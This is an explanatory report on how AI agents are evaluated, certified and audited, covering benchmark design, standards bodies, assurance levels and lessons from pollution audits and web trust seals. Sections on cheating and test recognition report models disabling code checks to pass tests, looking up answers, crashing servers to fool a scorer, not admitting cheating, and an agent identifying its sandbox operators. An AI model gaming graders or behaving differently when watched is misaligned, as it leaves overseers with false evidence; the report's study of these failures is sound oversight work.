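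CAISSI is working on the same problem. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

The trials will be slow even under better rules. METR warns that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles, so a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Finding large uplift in the old model would still be useful, since the new one is probably at least as capable, but finding none would offer little reassurance about the new model.

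Automated tests are much faster, but they too can distort what evaluators measure. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its first guide for third-party evaluators. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It advises them to check automated graders, which are often language models, against human judgements on a representative sample.

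### Prompts, tools and computing power

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it a poor prompt. Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". UK AISI's trends report found that better access to tools consistently raised models' scores on its cyber evaluations, according to the trade association techUK. Larger computing budgets have a similar effect.

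A claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous is only as strong as the effort evaluators made to get the model to do it. But if they keep adjusting prompts until the model does well on one set of questions, its score will overstate how well it does on others.

NAAIMES sensibly advises evaluators comparing models to grade outputs in the same way every time, but to decide whether to give every model the same prompt based on their purpose. To find the upper limit of what each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each. To predict how a customer service tool will perform, they should copy the conditions in which people will use it. A certificate is hard to interpret if it doesn't record which approach the assessor took.

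### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions or answers private, as CAISI does with PortBench. An agent with internet access can also find the answers online during the test, even if they were published after it was trained.

In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past agent evaluations for cheating, and staff confirmed each case. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. They divide it into "solution contamination", in which the model finds the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it passes the automatic scorer's checks without doing the task.

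| Benchmark | Intended task | How models cheated | Share of runs (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking competitions | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Read a later version that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
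| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Attack a server through a particular known flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes. It also found that it had accidentally left the answer to one Cybench puzzle in a file that agents could open.

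These rates are mostly low, but 4.8% is larger than the 3-point gap between the two models in the earlier example. If one model cheats more than another, cheating alone could determine which one scores higher. Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that counts as the answer, though none succeeded.

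Newer models still cheat on evaluations. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It tested three recent OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, and CyberScoop quotes its finding that all five attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. These results are compatible with CAISI's low rates, because CAISI tested older models and counted only successful cheating.

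Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. CAISI adds that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so evaluators probably need AI tools to read transcripts at scale. These tools also miss some cheating, so CAISI's figures are minimums.

### Models that recognise tests

In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. This shows that some models can find out who is watching them, but not that they behave better when they know.

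If models do behave differently under test, running more trials won't help. An agent that protects client data only when it recognises the mock project could pass 30,000 runs and then leak data in its first week of real use. Car makers have designed vehicles to do well in particular crash tests, but a car can't recognise the laboratory and change its behaviour. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has asked NIST to speed up work on what researchers call evaluation awareness.

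Certifiers of ordinary products rely on later checks to catch what the first test missed. Such checks are becoming more difficult for AI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

An accurate certificate for an AI agent would therefore be narrow. It would state only that the agent met a limit under specific conditions, which is much less than most people understand by "certified safe". It would list the model version, the tools, the computing budget and the number of trials, and describe how the assessor searched the logs for cheating. It would lapse when the developer changed the model.

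### What the laboratories agree on

To issue such a certificate, an assessor would need a common method. Government laboratories have been working on one through NAAIMES, a network they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

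The members published eight points of agreement in February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin. They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, give uncertainty estimates, check transcripts or use some other quality control, and consider how a system performs in different languages. The members could not settle five questions:

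- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- how much to publish about methods that could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it

Some members have since offered answers. France's institute advises evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, run tests that need few resources first, and go deeper only if those find something. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favours openness by default but would withhold sensitive details such as chemical and biological test data or jailbreak methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes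 good reporting as a precondition for meaningful oversight.

The eight points are unlikely to provoke much disagreement, partly because they leave out specific numbers. Two laboratories could follow all of them and still use different tools, pass marks and numbers of trials.

The July guide is more detailed but covers only automated tests that someone else has already built, mostly capability tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift trials, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an assessor can learn how to produce a sound score but not how to base a safety claim on it. The members plan to address agent testing next.

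The Network also runs joint tests. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes one exercise in which the UK, Singapore and Japan led work on testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. For certification, the most useful result of such an exercise would be a measure of how much laboratories' scores differ when they test the same model in the same way. CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differed by a few points, even though CAISI took part both times. If a pass mark doesn't allow for such differences, developers have a reason to try several laboratories until one happens to give their model a passing score.

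NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also describes CAISI's participation in the Network as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. This aim need not bias advice about error bars, but it may matter more if the members try to agree on which risks deserve a standard.

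### NIST's drafts and its hidden tests

Much of the Network's guide builds on NIST's AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST took comments on the first draft until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". AI 800-3 covers statistics. NIST presents AI 800-4, on monitoring after deployment, as a summary of current practices and challenges drawn from workshops and published research, and it doesn't yet give assessors a method they could apply.

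In August, NIST proposed a more general scheme. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method by which an organisation designs its own assessment. The AI system goes through a set of "events" that produce data on the qualities the organisation cares about. A hospital and a bank could use the same framework and end up with quite different tests. This is useful for deciding whether to adopt a tool, but the framework is a weak basis for certificates because two assessments designed this way can't easily be compared. The draft's definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are also unsettled, and NIST has asked for comments on them.

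NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is more concrete. Outside organisations supply datasets that they have never released, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests itself in a closed environment, with the same data and scoring for every model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three opening tasks:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons (641 trials)
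- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials)
- recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials)

Keeping test data hidden protects against leaked questions, but a small sample still limits what a result can establish. Even a perfect score on all 10,000 genome trials would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. NIST's *FAQs* warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and says that a published result is not an endorsement. NIST will post every result under the name of the organisation that submitted the model, which might deter a company that expects to do badly. None of the three tasks concerns the dangers that CAISSI tests for.

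AITE requires data owners and developers to trust NIST with their material. CAISI has been looking for ways to reduce this reliance on trust. In March 2026 it agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that stays with its owner. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the aim is to allow rigorous evaluations even when the data, the model or the benchmark must remain confidential. If this works, a private assessor could test a model on secret questions without giving the developer the questions or receiving the model.

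### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard that the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI. An auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns people to carry it out, assesses risks and effects on the public, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. A company that passes usually holds its certificate for three years, with a smaller audit each year.

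The standard sets no limit on how often a model may leak data, give false answers or help an attacker, and the auditor doesn't test for these things. The coding agent company could be certified even if its product leaked data in 12 of every 1,000 runs, as long as it had a working procedure for identifying and dealing with the risk. The certificate also covers only the activities within its stated scope, so a buyer needs to check that the scope includes the product they are buying.

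There is still a good case for certifying management. Procedures change more slowly than models, so the certificate doesn't expire with each new version, and auditors have decades of experience with similar standards for quality and information security. A company with clear responsibilities and good records is probably more likely to notice a leak and fix it. But the certificate doesn't give buyers evidence about the model's behaviour.

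Other standards in the same family give guidance on AI risk management and impact assessment, or set rules for the bodies that certify against 42001. Standards for test methods are less developed. A report published by NIST lists methods and metrics for testing AI among the subjects on which people urgently want standards. Committees seldom check whether an AI standard achieves its goals, such as reducing harm, and the report outlines a way to do so.

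### When to write the standards

One argument for setting test standards soon is that, without them, each assessor invents its own method, buyers can't compare the results, and a developer can choose the assessor whose method suits it. European legislators are also counting on harmonised standards to fill in the details of the AI Act.

The case for waiting is that a committee may standardise a method that turns out to be bad. CAISI once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access because agents needed to download software for the tasks. It did not learn that some were downloading the answers until it searched the logs. If a standard had already required that set-up, assessors would have had to keep using it until a committee revised the standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that existing international standards are often abstract,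 were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly for it. It recommends combining their rigour with the more specific safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves.

Officials in both countries favour waiting before they set standards, at least for now. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) proposed working out good practice with developers first, which could "later inform formal technical standards", and said AISI did not want to impose requirements. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that an official said NIST would look at standardising evaluations later.

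Committees don't have to standardise everything at once, though. They could settle now what an assessor must report, including the number of trials, the error bars, the model version, the tools used and how the assessor checked for cheating, because those requirements would remain useful as models improved. Committees could put the tasks and pass marks in annexes with short expiry dates. Buyers would still have to judge what failure rate to accept, but they could see what each assessor had done.

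It is still uncertain whether any of this would change what developers do. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and so is the Network's. The clearest changes so far have been in the testing laboratories. After its search for cheating, CAISI began revising how it runs SWE-bench Verified and decided to adopt a version of CVE-Bench with fewer loopholes.

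## Private assessors: access, independence and levels of assurance

Private organisations also test frontier models, and could eventually do far more of this work than government laboratories have the staff for. Developers currently decide what these organisations see and how long they have, and can influence what they publish. Some also rely on developers for money.

### Who tests frontier models now

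*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that the field had only a few hundred full-time staff, including those at government institutes. METR employed between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Many private assessors specialise: Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce concentrates on what happens inside a model. Their funding is a mixture of donations and developers' fees.

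Developers treat outside assessors as a supplement to their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes a process in which a company's internal team first measures what a model can do, then judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Third parties may confirm or add to either stage "where appropriate", which in practice means when the company invites them.

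Most assessors use the same interface as any paying customer. The few who get access before launch usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days. They also face caps on the number of requests, faults that appear hours into a run, and developers who change the model halfway through the test. Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the assessors' questions, and such training could make those questions unreliable for testing the next model.

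Each contract is private, and the terms vary. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, mention outside testers but usually don't name them. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

Three assessments from 2025, among the most searching that Brundage and colleagues describe, all depended at important points on material that the developer supplied and the assessors couldn't fully check. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR reviewed the company's reasoning, test results and descriptions of safeguards. METR also read unredacted material, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR included a forecast about the company's later models, based partly on OpenAI's private statements about its plans. When OpenAI was preparing to release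 the weights of gpt-oss, outside reviewers criticised drafts of its risk assessment, particularly its work on fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks.

By September 2026, key companies had gone further and committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Much will depend on who chooses what the evaluators examine and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

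The need for future access may influence an assessor more than its fee does. If an assessor publishes a harsh report, the developer can give the next round of early access to someone else. Some groups avoid this problem because they don't need the access. In a comment under the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote that losing official relations with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A group that doesn't depend on access can speak freely, but it will usually see less of developers' work.

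### Auditing the company as well as its models

Brundage and colleagues want something much closer to financial auditing. They propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if the proposal were widely adopted.

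The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customer data
- harmful social effects that emerge from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

This list covered all of the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or that did not cause very serious harm. This is a fairly weak check, because a database of past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet. By design, the list excludes slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

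Their main departure from current practice is to audit the company. An auditor could correctly find a developer's best-known chatbot safe and still misjudge the developer's safety. The company might use a riskier model internally, with wider permissions than the public version. It might loosen a filter the week after the test. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, as when an agent links many harmless-looking steps into an attack. Or the servers that store the chatbot's weights might be insecure, which could let a thief steal the model and run it without any filters. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

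The auditor would therefore look at models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because a large, unannounced training run could be the company's most dangerous activity. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its culture encourages people to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third party that had explicitly assessed a frontier developer's safety culture.

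### The four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model can't know as much as one who spends two years inside the company, yet both might publish a report headed "independent audit". The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. The costs below are rough estimates from the proposal, described there as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
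|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Nearly everything the company states | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules this time" |
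| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, relevant staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has made no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | "The company is complying, even if it has tried to evade us" |

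Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use a model without safeguards unless the safety team has approved it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, interviews a few key people and reports that nothing looks badly wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor compares a sample of approvals with the logs and asks engineers what happens in practice. This would probably expose carelessness, but a dishonest company could keep an unapproved model out of the sample. At AAL-3, the auditor monitors every model continuously and can question anyone involved. At AAL-4, the auditor considers that the company may have forged the logs and inspects the machines that produce them.

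The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, provided companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on methods.

Each level combines requirements for time, access, method and independence, and an audit may not meet all four at the same level. For example, an auditor might have AAL-2 access for only three weeks, and the company would have an incentive to advertise the audit as AAL-2. A cautious reader would judge the audit by the lowest level it reached on any of the four.

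### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

At these levels an auditor has to establish that the company has hidden nothing important, which is much harder than checking what it has shown. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety filter in seconds.

Auditors can partly address this problem by accounting for computing power. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If an auditor can verify how the company used 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained, so the auditor can rule out only secret training runs that would have needed more than that. This requires trustworthy records of what each chip did, and methods for proving that a training run happened as described are still being researched.

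The evidence that would convince an auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same problem when verifying warheads. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they take too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have used OpenMined's software to run an evaluation in which each side kept its material secret, though only with small models not in commercial use.

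The auditor then has to continue all this work, because one change to a model can invalidate a finding from the week before. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they described both dates as uncertain.

A cheaper approach is to put auditors inside the company permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful AI companies. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. An embedded auditor would notice far more than a visiting one, but might grow sympathetic to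 the colleagues they see every day.

### A prototype for ordinary AI systems

Most organisations that use AI are nowhere near the frontier and need a simpler procedure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built one at Carnegie Mellon University. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch
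- interview questions for everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and people whom the system affects
- a scoring grid that rates both the process and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for the final report

The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades, whose wording the researchers took from financial auditing. The lowest grade means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge the system.

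The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also presented the procedure to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would not have found. Managers at the private firm had pushed the project through, despite little evidence that it would work, because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the system. At the housing agency, an employee who used the system couldn't get concrete information about how it affected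 people who needed homes.

This evidence is encouraging but early. The researchers applied their own procedure retrospectively to existing systems and did not collect the data, code or performance records, so they tested only the process half of the method. They say that proving its value would take a study over several years with a comparison group. The funders included NIST and PwC, which sells assurance services.

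The experts mostly found the procedure clear, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another said internal teams know the business better and could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues concluded that companies currently have too little incentive to take part. So a developer that can choose its own assessor will probably want one that won't cause trouble.

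### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Financial auditing shows how badly the usual arrangement, in which a company pays its own auditor, can go wrong. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor paid that much by one client risks losing a lot of income if it challenges the client's accounts.

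The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

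Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
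- An independent agency re-checked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

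The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these plants acted because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports, and the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Few studies of any assurance scheme trace its effects from how auditors behave to how much harm companies do.

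The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

The main lesson from Gujarat seems to hold for AI auditing. Proposals for AI audits include many safeguards that Gujarat already had, such as certification, conflict-of-interest rules and penalties for bad work, but these did little while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require a different source of payment only from AAL-3 upwards, so the developer could still pay for every audit that is feasible today. They call for urgent research into alternatives, and suggest funding from insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation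 Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to handle funding and accreditation.

Cost shouldn't be the obstacle to AAL-2 audits. At the proposal's minimum price, auditing ten frontier developers once a year would cost roughly $10 million in total, which is very little for companies of this size.

Random assignment is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had enough auditors doing the same job for a lottery to make sense. Only a few organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and some of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies that need auditing. A central body could still choose the assessor, even if it had only two or three candidates.

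Re-checks depend on an agreed measure. In Gujarat the second team measured the same pollutant in the same place, but something like safety culture has no agreed measure to repeat. Even with one, small distortions are hard to detect. Suppose an AI assessor reports that a coding agent leaked data in 2 of 1,000 runs and a re-check finds 12 leaks in another 1,000. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If the re-check finds 5, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and an honest assessor could easily have got the lower figure. Duflo and colleagues could expose small distortions because they had readings from hundreds of plants. There are far fewer frontier developers, so an assessor who was slightly too generous might go unnoticed for years.

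Two other differences matter at least as much. Gujarat's plants had to let the auditors in, whereas AI developers can usually refuse, so even an assessor paid by someone else may still need the developer's consent for access. Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant that broke the rules. If nobody with such powers reads an AI audit, more honest reporting by the auditor may not change what the developer does.

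Even so, parts of the Gujarat system would work now. A state laboratory could repeat a random sample of private assessors' automated tests and publish how closely the results agreed. It should check for overstated risks as well as understated ones, since an assessor whose donors fear an AI catastrophe might exaggerate.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers can also test AI products without an invitation, but they take a legal risk. Developers' terms of service generally forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. These terms are meant to stop criminals, but a researcher who breaks them to report a flaw could lose their account or be sued. CAISI's agreements exempt only its own testers. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, software security has developed legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for people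 who find flaws, but general-purpose AI has not.

Special permission can't always solve this. To find out whether a developer notices someone spreading a harmful task across several accounts, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer. If the developer knows which accounts to expect, the test can't show whether it would notice a real attempt.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect testers from lawsuits and suspension if they followed published rules, disclosed flaws responsibly and didn't misuse what they found. Developers could offer most of this now by changing their terms. Hired auditors may need protection too, because a developer could ruin a small firm by suing it over an honest report that lowered the developer's share price. But a law that shielded auditors too broadly might leave nobody liable when an audited model caused harm, so Brundage and colleagues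 would protect only auditors who followed good practice.

### Secrets, costs and false comfort

Developers' most obvious objection is that auditors could leak their secrets. An auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas between them, and a spy might find it easier to infiltrate a small non-profit than the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) accepts that the danger is real but still recommends substantial access to models' internals, with tight controls and layered defences. Companies do something similar in mergers, when a few people from the buyer's side study the seller's confidential records in a sealed-off environment. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, on machines that it monitors, with no single auditor seeing everything. These measures address most of the objection for documents and interviews. For the weights of the most capable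 models, even a small extra chance of theft might outweigh what the auditor would learn, and the auditor may be able to run the necessary tests without holding a copy.

Cost is a weaker objection to the frontier proposal, which applies only to developers within about a year of the best models. A start-up could still fall into that group, and $300,000 would hurt it far more than Google. If audits remain voluntary, companies that skip them will also have lower costs than competitors that don't. The Carnegie Mellon procedure for ordinary AI systems is much lighter, with interviews of one or two hours each, but participants still worried about the time and expense. The researchers suggest concentrating on the start of a project, when problems cost least to fix.

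The most serious objection is that an audit may reassure people without making them safer. Auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, yet the public tends to assume that an audit rules it out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

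Brundage and colleagues reply that a stated assurance level tells readers how much they can rely on a report. This would help an insurer or a government buyer, but most people will probably hear only that a model "passed". The quality of the auditors also matters. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors under the White House's accord with AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to do it.

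Auditors could reduce false comfort by reporting what they weren't allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do. If a developer let an assessor test its chatbot but not interview its safety team, it would then have to publish a report that mentioned the refusal or explain why it had none to publish.

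## Who checks the assessors

A developer that agrees to an outside assessment usually chooses the assessor. In September 2026 several large AI companies signed an accord with the White House in which they promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour.

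Suppose two firms offer to certify coding agents. One spends two months on each assessment and fails a third of its clients, while the other spends a week and fails almost nobody. Their certificates look similar, so a hospital buying an agent can't tell which one took more work. The developer can tell, and will probably choose the quick firm, which charges less and is more likely to pass its agent. Even a developer with an excellent agent gains little from the strict firm, because buyers won't pay extra for a difference they can't see. The strict firm then loses business until it relaxes its standards or closes.

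Reputation should correct this eventually, but it works slowly when failures are rare. A leak of client data may come to light years after the assessment, and the victims may never learn who certified the agent.

### Website trust seals

In the late 1990s, shoppers could not easily tell whether a website would sell their email address or infect their computer. Private certifiers began selling seals for trustworthy sites to display, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed them as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year.

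*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified websites with uncertified ones, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two competing certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

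| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a shopper more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed shopper would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and when the analysis allowed for a site's popularity and type. These checks help to rule out the possibility that the gap arose only because complex sites are more likely both to seek certification and to fail an automated test.

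TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had to assume that sites' behaviour hadn't changed over the years.

TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman (2006) noted that certifiers of this kind earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

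TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. These figures don't show that certified sites treated visitors well. TRUSTe could more fairly have objected to the measure used, because its rules covered privacy practices and a site could follow them while bundling adware with its downloads. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But shoppers probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

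BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did, and Edelman judges its seal to have had limited but positive value. The evidence is thin, because even if its 287 sites had been no better than average, three or fewer would have failed by chance about one time in 14. The stricter process was slow and attracted few customers. BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued operating.

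Companies that buy AI systems are better placed than web shoppers because they can employ people to read an assessor's full report. They would still need to know what a good assessment contains.

### PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants from Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled most of them with industrial silicone in place of approved medical gel. European law required PIP to hire a private inspection body, known as a notified body, to check its design and quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

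In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's lawsuit, the EU's Court of Justice described how TÜV had inspected PIP. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. PIP's founder later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

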